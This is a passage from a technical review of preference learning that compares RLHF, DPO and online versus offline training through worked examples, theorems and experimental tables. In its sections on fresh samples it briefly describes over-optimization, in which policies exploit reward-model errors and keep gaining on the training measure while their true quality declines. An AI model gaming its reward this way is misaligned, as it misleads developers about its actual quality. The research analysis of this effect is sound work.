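which is about 5 when *k* = 10. Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help, because different populations can produce exactly the same data.

RLHF has a weaker guarantee than this optimum. When the KL penalty is negligible, it selects the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. Its distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, or 25 when *k* = 10. If the policy must stay close to the reference model, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with *k*. DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF in this analysis, so these results apply to both.

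The exponential case depends on which responses people compare. The following numbers illustrate it with *k* = 5:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

C has the highest average utility, but suppose the reference model almost never writes it, so a policy near the reference model can only choose between A and B. A beats B in 71% of direct comparisons. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, however, the fitted scores depend on how A and B do against C. A beats C 3.2% of the time and B beats C 3.6% of the time, so B gets the higher score. The policy then favors B, although A's average utility is more than six times B's.

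Each user here follows a Bradley-Terry model, but the combined preferences don't, so no single set of scores can reproduce all three win rates. The fit is most accurate on the pairs that appear most often, which may not be the choices the policy will face. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared responses come from the reference model, as in the original DPO recipe.

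They show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. Without fitting scores, this method searches for a policy whose responses win at least half their comparisons against any other policy within the same KL limit. In the example, a policy that writes B would lose to one that writes A, so the method would favor A. It still can't recover how strong preferences are when the comparisons don't reveal this, and in the earlier example with two responses it would also favor A.

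Other methods try to model groups of raters. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes EM-DPO, which infers different types of preference and learns a policy for each, and MinMax-DPO, which then selects a policy that limits the largest regret of any group. Identifying the groups usually requires several comparisons from the same person or other information about the raters, which a dataset with one anonymous comparison per person lacks.

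In an aggregate preference rate, disagreement between raters looks the same as labeling error. An observed rate of 77% could mean that 95% of people agree and 20% of the labels are wrong, or that the labels are correct and 23% of people prefer the other response. Correcting for flipped labels would recover the true margin in the first case, but in the second it would treat a real minority preference as a mistake. The DPO loss and RLHF's reward model both use only the observed rate, so neither can distinguish the two cases.

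## Whether a policy can double as a reward model

DPO uses one network as both policy and reward model, so any limit on the probabilities that network can produce also limits the scores it can learn. As a result, DPO may not match RLHF even with accurate labels, good coverage and unlimited comparisons.

### Strong and weak models

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO given unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so the only limit is what the networks can represent. In the table, a strong reward model is one that can reproduce the true scores, and a strong policy is one that can represent the optimal policy π\*. Performance is the value of the RLHF objective computed with the true scores.

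| | Strong reward model | Weak reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong policy** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| **Weak policy** | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win |

An example with three responses shows how RLHF can outperform DPO. A and B have a true score of 1, C has a true score of 0, and the reference model generates each a third of the time. The policy has only one adjustable number, *u*, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^*u*, e^−*u* and 1. It can make C rarer only by favoring A over B or B over A.

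With accurate scores and β = 0.1, RLHF moves *u* to about 10 or −10. The policy then writes the same good response, either A or B, almost every time and C about once in 22,000. It loses variety, but the average score rises from 0.67 to nearly 1, a gain larger than the KL penalty of 0.11.

DPO leaves *u* at 0 for every β. Raising *u* would fit the comparisons between A and C better but those between B and C worse, and it would wrongly separate A from B. The best overall fit is the reference model, which produces C a third of the time.

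DPO does better if the restriction applies to the reward model instead. Suppose the policy can assign any probabilities, but the reward model must give C the average of the scores for A and B. The closest fit to the same comparisons gives all three responses equal scores, so RLHF has no reward differences to optimize and returns the reference model. DPO fits the comparisons exactly and reaches the true optimum, which at β = 0.1 splits almost all the probability evenly between A and B. Better reinforcement learning would not help RLHF, because its reward model scores C the same as the other two.

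Either the reward model or the policy could plausibly fall short in practice. Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. But a reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to turn those scores into a probability for every token that accounts for what might follow it. Shi and colleagues therefore expect a policy to fall short more easily than a reward model of the same size.

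DPO's win over PPO in the original 2023 experiments has been attributed to a weak reward model. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the film-review experiment DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true scores.

When the reward model and the policy are both weak but can express the same set of scores, RLHF and offline DPO produce the same policy. If one model can express more than the other, either method can produce the better policy, and a more flexible reward model doesn't always help RLHF.

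### When fresh samples help

Online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO when the reward model and the policy share the same limits. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, A, B and C have scores of 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, and *u* must stay between −2 and 2. RLHF and offline DPO both produce A about 59% of the time. Online DPO samples A more often as training proceeds, which gives comparisons involving A more weight. It ends up producing A 87% of the time, the highest rate this policy can reach.

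Fresh samples don't help if A and B both score 12 and the reward model is strong. In that case, RLHF moves *u* to its limit and lowers the probability of C from 33% to 12%, but online DPO stays at the reference model. It stays there even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO's updates close to those of RLHF.

The difference comes from how each method treats large score gaps. RLHF counts a gap of 12 in full. DPO fits preference rates, which can't exceed 100%, so a gap of 12 (a rate of 99.9994%) has almost the same effect on the loss as a gap of 5 (99.3%). Shi and colleagues prove that PILAF's approximation to RLHF can become less accurate as the range of scores grows and as the implicit reward fits the scores less well. A weak policy can make it impossible for the implicit reward to fit the scores well.

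Shi and colleagues also tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They used a separate model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Both RLHF and DPO used fresh samples, and RLHF used a regression loss instead of PPO.

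RLHF outperformed online DPO when only the policy was weak, but did worse when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially poor reward model. When both were strong, RLHF's advantage grew as the researchers multiplied the true scores by larger constants.

These results match the theory, but the test with a weak reward model gave DPO better information than RLHF. DPO learned from preference probabilities computed with the true reward, while RLHF used only the weak model's scores. A developer without access to the true reward would need another judge for online DPO, and that judge could be as inaccurate as the weak reward model.

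### DPO as a projection

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives a general description of what DPO learns when the policy is weak. Let 𝓡 be the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, and let *n*(*y*, *y′*) be the number of comparisons between two responses to a prompt. With Bradley-Terry labels and enough data, DPO finds

$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{y,y'} n(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y')\big),$$

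where *p\** is the true preference probability and *p_r* is the probability that the scores *r* imply. This is a projection: DPO picks the expressible scores whose predictions are closest to the true preferences. If the true scores are in 𝓡, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the pairs that appear most often have the most influence.

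The paper's example uses the same one-number policy, with true scores of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Comparisons between A and C favor a positive *u*, while comparisons involving B favor a negative one. The last row of the table comes from maximizing the RLHF objective directly with β = 1, the value that reproduces the paper's DPO figures.

| Training | A | B | C | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
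| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other pair | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with accurate scores | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

On the unbalanced dataset, DPO made the best response the least likely. IPO and DPO-Positive also favored A over B, but their average scores fell only to 0.97.

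Poor coverage can't explain the failure, because the reference model produces each of the three responses a third of the time, which satisfies global coverage with a constant of 3. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO requires accurately learned scores as well as coverage, and this policy cannot learn the scores accurately.

### Adding scores the policy can't express

AuxDPO, the paper's proposed fix, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response. The offsets help to fit the labels during training, but the finished policy doesn't use them. Without a constraint, they could fit every label on their own and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore requires that

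$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=0.$$

For small changes to the policy, RLHF's solution depends on the scores only through this same average, with the score *r* in place of δ. Offsets that satisfy the condition therefore change the scores but not RLHF's solution.

In the example, the gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so A and B must have equal offsets. The true scores (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express by setting *u* to −0.5, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the offsets supply. This sum fits every comparison exactly, so it no longer matters how often each pair appears.

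The argument is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum has *u* near −1, so AuxDPO moves only about half as far as it should.

AuxDPO also outperformed DPO on language models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions instead raised accuracy to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when only a small part of the network was trainable, as one would expect if the policy's limits were the problem. AuxDPO used up to 82 GiB of memory per GPU, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

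It is less certain that AuxDPO helped for the reason the theory gives. The theory assigns an offset to every possible response, but the implementation assigns them only to responses in the dataset. A large network has far more weights than the dataset has responses, so the gradients are usually linearly independent, and only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. The implementation enforces the constraint loosely within each batch and adds a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The language-model experiments also didn't include RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap.

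### Learning a simple reward from limited data

When data are limited, DPO may do worse than RLHF even if both models are strong. Shi and colleagues study responses of two tokens, where the first token's direct contribution to the score depends on only *k* of its *d* features. A reward model has to learn only the weights on those *k* features. In a DPO policy, the probability of the first token must also reflect how good the second is likely to be. That can depend on all *d* features in their construction, so the policy has to learn a more complicated function from the same comparisons.

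Error here means the average squared difference between the true and learned margins on the pairs in the dataset. With *n* pairs and constants left out, the bounds are

$$\text{DPO: }\;\frac{d}{n},\qquad\qquad \text{reward learning: }\;\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}.$$

The reward-learning bound uses an ℓ1 penalty, which charges the model for the total size of its weights and so pushes most of them to zero. For *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 10, *k* log *d* is about 92. The DPO bound is larger only when

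$$n<\frac{d^2}{k\log d}\approx\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{92}\approx 1.1\text{ million}.$$

Shi and colleagues also analyze an ℓ0 estimator, which allows at most *k* nonzero weights and has an error of order *k* log *d* / *n*.

| Preference pairs | DPO | Reward learning, ℓ1 | Reward learning, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.0092 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.00092 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.0096 | 0.000092 |
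| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.00096 | 0.00000092 |

The advantage of the ℓ1 method thus disappears at roughly a million pairs. Even below that number, the bounds don't prove that DPO is worse, because *d*/*n* is only an upper limit on its error there. The proof that DPO can't do better than *d*/*n* applies only once *n* reaches about *d*², or 100 million pairs, and by then the ℓ1 bound is larger than DPO's.

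The ℓ0 estimator gives a proven separation, and its bound is about 109 times smaller than DPO's at every *n*. But a direct search for the best 10 of 10,000 features would have to consider more than 10^33 combinations.

Both estimators are also designed to exploit sparsity. A reward model trained in the usual way, without a penalty or limit on its weights, has the same *d*/*n* guarantee as DPO in this setting. Real rewards may also be less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model can work well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its final-layer weights. If the reward used 5% of 10,000 features, *k* would be 500, and the ℓ1 advantage would end at about 22,000 pairs.

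The experiment with GPT-2 Large used 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, labeled for either overall quality or safety. As the dataset shrank, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of preference. This fits the prediction that reward learning needs less data, but the experiment didn't vary sparsity, and the two kinds of model also generalize differently for other reasons.

### How well the implicit reward ranks new responses

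Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured how often each kind of reward gave the preferred response a higher score. They trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

On pairs from the training source, the implicit reward and the separate reward model performed about equally well, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the separate model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by a mean of 3% and a maximum of 7% under these shifts.

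The other datasets differed in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also ran tests with Gemma 2B that changed only one of the two. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B models write the answers and GPT-4 label them. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

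The likely cause is how each model computes its score. A separate reward model scores the hidden embedding of the whole response, while DPO's implicit reward adds up the changes in the log-probability of each token. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how one training step changes each model's scores for other responses.

In a separate reward model, raising one response's score also tends to raise the scores of responses with similar hidden embeddings, including paraphrases if the network represents them similarly. A policy's implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens. For example, training that makes an answer more likely to begin with "Certainly" may make "Sure" less likely in the same position, even though it means the same thing. Razin and colleagues show that raising the implicit reward of one response can leave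 a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it.

They tested this by training both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The separate reward models were usually more accurate, both on ordinary held-out responses and on paraphrased or translated ones. On two mathematics datasets and one coding dataset, however, the implicit reward did as well or better, so it is not weaker on all unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues tested chat, instruction following and summarization, where the same content can take many forms, but not code or mathematical reasoning.

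Another proposed explanation is that the implicit reward performs worse because the policy must learn to generate good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues found evidence against this in a graph problem, where the implicit reward picked the correct answer 99.3% of the time even though the policy never generated a correct answer.

The weaker ranking matters most when developers use the implicit reward to label new pairs. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B, using either the implicit reward or a separate reward model to label the policy's new responses. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% after the initial DPO training to 11.1% with the implicit reward and 13.9% with the separate model. Both runs began with the same policy and used the same original preference data, so the extra gain came from training a separate network to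 score the responses.

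## Fixed comparisons against fresh samples

In practice, training on fresh samples usually works better than fitting a policy directly to a fixed set of preference pairs, even when both methods use the same loss. This is surprising because RLHF's reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO would use, so the fresh samples it scores add no human judgments. Fitting the reward model may even lose some of the information in the pairs, so we would expect direct fitting to do at least as well.

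Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that the two approaches coincide under ideal conditions. In the simplest version there is no reference model, β is 1, and a policy's score for a response is its log-probability. Suppose the reward model can express exactly the scores that some available policy can express in this way. Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy are then the same problem, so the best-fitting reward is log π̂, where π̂ is the best-fitting policy. RLHF next looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, which takes the place of the KL penalty here. That quantity is

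$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

It reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π̂. Reinforcement learning thus returns the policy that direct fitting had already found.

A second version includes the reference model. It also requires that the network can express the policies that fit the pairs best, which rules out the misspecified policies of the previous section. Neither version depends on the number of pairs or their coverage. But both assume perfect optimization, and if many policies fit the pairs equally well, the proof shows only that the two methods have the same set of solutions. Training can still find different members of that set.

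### The same loss with two sources of data

Tang and colleagues measured the gap in a setting where they controlled the true preferences. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human comparisons, then used it as a "golden" judge, in place of human raters, to relabel every pair in the dataset. Offline training used these pairs directly. For online training, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label new pairs from the current policy. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters, and both kinds of training used the IPO loss. For evaluation, they used the golden judge to compare each trained policy with a fixed, strong one.

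Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence from the SFT model on four datasets for summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model. This is over-optimization, in which the policy keeps improving on the measure used in training while its true quality declines. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarization and helpfulness. Offline training had the advantage of a search over learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while online training used a single configuration that earlier work had tuned on the summarization data.

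One possible reason is that an online run produces more varied responses than the fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run. Offline training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because it starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again. The results were little better than with the original dataset, except on the general chat data, where offline training came close to online training.

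In the original order, each pair comes from the current policy. After shuffling, an update may use responses that the policy wouldn't generate until thousands of steps later, or that it stopped generating long before.

This weakens coverage as an explanation, but it doesn't refute Song and colleagues' theorem. The saved pairs cover the policies that the online run passed through. A run on the shuffled pairs can drift toward responses that those pairs may not cover, and the loss doesn't measure that drift.

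How much the order matters also depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair. Shuffled online data then worked about as well as online training, so coverage could explain most of the gap. Imitation doesn't directly lower the probability of rejected responses, and lowering it may be what makes badly timed pairs harmful, through the squeezing effect.

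### Better responses did not close the gap

To test another possible explanation, that the original responses were too poor, Tang and colleagues replaced both responses in every pair with samples from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and had the golden judge label them. The model trained offline on these pairs was only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policy that generated the data. Similarly, in Geng and colleagues' Qwen experiment, training on pairs from much stronger models made the model worse.

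Pairs that mixed responses from two policies helped separate the effect of quality from the effect of closeness to the starting policy. In one dataset, the SFT model wrote one response and an online policy from step 800 wrote the other. In another, the two responses came from online policies at steps 800 and 4,000. The first dataset worked better, although both contained large differences in quality. Neither was clearly better than the original pairs, which were already close to the SFT model's output because it had learned to imitate them. It helped to have at least one response that the starting policy was likely to write.

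These experiments used small models that were old even in 2024. Tang and colleagues also tried policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. As the policy grew, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank on two of three datasets. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly. Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss for everything except the imitation test and did not test PPO. Their results therefore isolate the effect of the data's source but don't measure the full difference between DPO and RLHF.

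### Ranking responses and writing them

Offline training teaches a policy to rank the two responses in each pair correctly, but better ranking alone may not close the gap with online training. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, yet they wrote worse responses than online policies, which ranked slightly under 50% correctly. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

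Online training compares new samples from the policy in each batch instead of reusing a fixed set of pairs. After the policy learns to rank one of its responses above another, it generates the first more often and the second less often, so the next batch contains different comparisons. Training keeps moving probability toward better responses without the policy retaining an ability to rank old ones. No policy in the experiment ranked its own new samples significantly better than chance.

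He and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it with Ultra-DPO, which adds a term for fresh samples to the DPO loss. During training, they drew two responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts and ranked each pair by the implicit reward. This ranking matched GPT-5.2's on 60.3% of pairs a fifth of the way through training and 54.6% at the end.

This helps to explain why He and colleagues' offline DPO policies kept gaining accuracy on held-out pairs after their win rate had begun to fall. A developer who chose a checkpoint by held-out accuracy could therefore pick one whose win rate had already dropped. The decline can be small. In the run that He and colleagues used to compare compute use, DPO's win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%.

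Low accuracy on old pairs is also poor evidence that an online policy has gone wrong. In He and colleagues' experiments, online methods eventually ranked fewer than half of held-out human comparisons correctly as KL divergence grew. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policies had exploited errors in the reward model. But Tang and colleagues' online policies ranked just as badly while winning more often under the judge that defined the true preferences. The policies in both experiments may have exploited such errors, but low accuracy on old pairs doesn't show that they did.

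### One extra round of samples

Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for every policy in their main comparison, which removes differences between PPO and DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, learned from the same pairs and had one additional layer. To create new pairs, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. GPT-4o then compared the trained policy's summaries with human-written ones. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates:

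| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not reported |
| DPO on new pairs from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on new pairs from that policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

DPO on new pairs from the SFT model beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, with the same starting point and the same number of updates. In another experiment, Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of human comparisons available to both methods, and the gap stayed between 10 and 12 points.

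They call the second method online DPO, but each run sampled only once, from its starting policy. The improvement therefore didn't require continuous sampling. In the last row, a reward model trained on the original pairs improved a policy that had already learned from those pairs. At 1.4 billion parameters, this extra round added 9.6 points, while a second pass over the original pairs added only 2.5.

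### Explanations that the experiment weakens

Swamy and colleagues argue that a stronger pull toward the reference model can't explain the gap, since both methods used the same DPO loss to penalize departure from that model. They also note that in earlier work, adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as HyPO does, had not fully closed the gap to online methods. This is evidence against the penalty being the whole explanation, but not against coverage playing a role. The original summaries came from various policies, while the new ones came from the policy that training would start from, so the new pairs better covered the responses that policy was likely to produce.

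A further test supports that reading. Swamy and colleagues built a new offline dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the better one. When both runs started from the SFT model, offline DPO on these pairs roughly matched DPO on pairs that the reward model had labeled. Much of the first gap therefore disappeared once the offline pairs came from the model where training started. But another round of sampling from the resulting DPO policy still improved it, so using pairs from the starting model did not provide all the benefit.

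They designed this test to check a different idea, that reward models gain more than policies from a varied dataset. If so, a narrow dataset should have removed the reward model's advantage, but the further improvement suggests that it didn't.

New samples might also make the optimization easier without adding information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku with a single solution easier to solve. To test this, Swamy and colleagues also sampled summaries for the prompts in the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the number of new pairs. The win rate barely changed, which is evidence against the idea, though the first batch may have already provided most of the benefit.

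Swamy and colleagues confirmed the finding of Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues that separate reward models generalize better than implicit rewards. They compared a separate reward model, a policy's log-probability used as a score, and the DPO implicit reward. The separate model predicted held-out preferences best, followed by the log-probability score and then the implicit reward. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. These results do not explain why models with the same starting weights and the same data should differ.

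### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues answer that many tasks have a generation-verification gap, meaning that a rule that recognizes good responses is simpler than a policy that produces them. For example, a judge checking a route through a maze needs to know only whether the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy that finds a route must know which way to turn in every part of the maze.

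Large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from relatively few examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. On this hypothesis, the reward model learns a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well under that rule. Together, the two stages search only among policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are not best for any simple reward.

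A second theorem makes this precise for policy classes that contain the optimal policy for the simple reward. In that case, RLHF gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the pairs while restricting the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by learning the reward first. The theorem doesn't contradict their equivalence result, because the reward model could in principle represent the same functions as the policy but differs in which of them it can learn from limited data. Shi and colleagues' example with two-token responses has a similar structure.

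Summarization appears to have such a gap. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger reward model brought no clear improvement.

If the hypothesis is right, the benefit of new samples should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first was to make writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. A round of DPO on new samples then improved the offline DPO policy's win rate by at most about 1 point.

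The second was to make judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L. This older measure of summary quality counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A perfect judge would need access to the reference summary for each post, and a policy with that access could copy it. With this measure, a new round of sampling gave no improvement over offline DPO. A second pass over the offline pairs raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

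Both predictions held, but both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave far fewer plausible responses, which makes good coverage easier. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that can't infer the reference text will label new samples badly, and bad labels would remove the benefit under almost any explanation. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points is also inconclusive. The hypothesis predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, but Swamy and colleagues suggest that it persists because summarization would need far more pairs than the dataset contains.

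### Where the best responses lie

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the benefit of fresh samples depends on how likely the reference model is to produce the best responses. If it already produces them often, a fixed dataset is likely to contain them, and training has to change the policy only slightly. If it rarely produces them, training must take the policy through intermediate responses that the original pairs don't represent well, and the reward model can guide it by scoring fresh samples at each stage.

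The researchers tested this with artificial preferences about length, which let them measure the true reward exactly. They trained a reward model on pairs of responses, then used it to train the policy with PPO. Each update used 64 responses, but they varied how many they collected at a time, from 64 to 256. When they collected 64, every update used responses from the newest policy, but when they collected 256, the fourth update used responses from a policy three updates old.

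| Preference | Best responses under the reference model | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter is better | Rare | Faster improvement and higher true reward |
| Closer to average length is better | Common | Little difference |
| Shorter is better, but most training pairs contain unusually short responses | Rare | Faster improvement, with larger gaps between schedules |

The same pattern appeared in a simpler problem where the learner had access to the exact reward, so old samples can be less useful even without reward-model errors. Fresher samples also helped in a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and preferences from AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback. That test used two reinforcement learning methods other than PPO.

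Tajwar and colleagues then applied the DPO loss to fresh pairs ranked by the reward model. When the best lengths were rare, this online DPO learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO or PPO. When the best length was average, all the methods performed about the same. So the DPO loss was not the obstacle in these tasks. It made better use of fresh samples than PPO because each update directly lowered the probability of the worse response as well as raising that of the better one.

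The average-length result is hard to explain if easy judging is enough to give online training an advantage, because length is easy to judge and offline DPO still did as well as the online methods. Swamy and colleagues could reply that the task was also easy for the policy, since the reference model already wrote responses of roughly the right length. Their two-word test also fits Tajwar and colleagues' account if good two-word summaries are more common than good long ones. A decisive test would use long responses that are easy to judge, hard to write and already common under the reference model, but these properties may seldom occur together.

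The explanations can also work together. Fresh samples let the reward model label responses that the policy is now likely to write. Those labels improve the policy if they are more accurate than the policy's own implicit reward. If judging responses is simpler than writing them, that would explain why the labels often are more accurate, and the distance between the policy's responses and the best ones would determine how much the policy could improve. Swamy and colleagues point out that the optimal policy could in theory be computed from a reward model without sampling, but this would require evaluating an astronomical number of possible responses, so the argument doesn't show that sampling is unnecessary in practice.

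### How fresh the samples must be

Online training would be slow if fresh samples had to come from the latest weights, because generating text takes much of the time. Several experiments suggest that some delay does little harm. When Tang and colleagues shuffled their online data slightly, performance stayed the same, but it fell significantly once the shuffling mixed pairs from widely separated stages of training.

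In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, online DPO, which refreshes the sampling model at every update, scored roughly 30 points higher than offline DPO. Refreshing the model every ten updates instead reduced that gain by only 1.5 points. Developers can use this "semi-online" schedule to generate responses in larger batches while training continues.

Reusing the same responses is another way to save time. In Tajwar and colleagues' test with short responses, PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. PPO limits the effect of responses whose probability has changed a lot since the policy generated them. A method that imitated the best of several samples improved when it used each one twice but performed worse with much heavier reuse, which pulls the policy back toward its earlier version. The DPO loss has no limit like PPO's, so it may tolerate less reuse.

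### When fresh samples do not help

The most recent comparison shows no general advantage for online training. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B with three losses, using each separately on fixed pairs and on fresh pairs labeled by a reward model. The third loss, SimPO, is a DPO variant that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. The HH-RLHF figures are win rates against the SFT model, and the UltraFeedback figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

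| Loss | HH-RLHF, fixed | HH-RLHF, fresh | UltraFeedback, fixed | UltraFeedback, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 81.7% | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 83.4% | 72.4% | 74.6% |
| SimPO | 83.0% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 74.0% |

Training on fresh pairs gave slightly worse results than training on fixed pairs with every loss on HH-RLHF, and slightly better results with every loss on UltraFeedback, though some of the differences are close to the variation between runs. The HH-RLHF result also depended on the judge. GPT-5.2 favored the policies trained on fixed pairs, while an independent reward model gave higher scores to those trained on fresh ones. The effects of fresh pairs here are much smaller than the 30-point gain Lanchantin and colleagues found. He and colleagues trained their reward model on the same dataset of pairs that offline DPO used, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues' reward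 model was not limited to the pairs available to offline DPO. A better reward model could account for part of the difference, though the models and prompts also differed.

Fresh samples can make a policy worse when a weak judge ranks them. He et al. took a policy trained with DPO, used its implicit reward to rank new responses, and ran another round of DPO. The policy's KL divergence from the SFT model rose from 17 to 62, but its win rate fell from 84.9% to 82.9%.

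Ultra-DPO uses the same implicit reward on fresh samples while still training on the human comparisons. Its success depends on giving the fresh samples a small weight. With a weight of 0.03, the win rate ended at 87.8%. With 0.05 it peaked at 86.9% and then collapsed to 54.9%, and with 0.1 it ended at 2.2%. At the best setting, Ultra-DPO needed 27.9 GPU-hours, compared with 18.7 for offline DPO, 30.6 for GRPO and 58.1 for PPO, including the time spent training reward models.

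An experiment with images isolates the effect of the labels. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, answer questions about diagrams and charts. They built preference pairs from its responses in two ways, one using coarse labels based on outcomes and the other using a checklist for each question, with separate scores for each essential fact or step. Before training, the model averaged 81.1 across three benchmarks. DPO on the pairs with outcome labels lowered the average to 75.8, and DPO on the checklist pairs raised it to 82.7. The responses were on-policy in both cases, so the difference came from how the researchers judged and selected them.

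## Why the DPO loss does not represent multi-step goals

Fresh samples and better labels change which responses DPO compares, but DPO still compares two responses to one prompt at a time. Many goals depend on more than one response. A tutoring system succeeds if the student can solve the problem at the end of the lesson, and a coding agent succeeds if the program works after dozens of edits and test runs. Whether the DPO loss can represent such a goal depends on what happens between the model's first action and the outcome.

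### Long horizons and interaction

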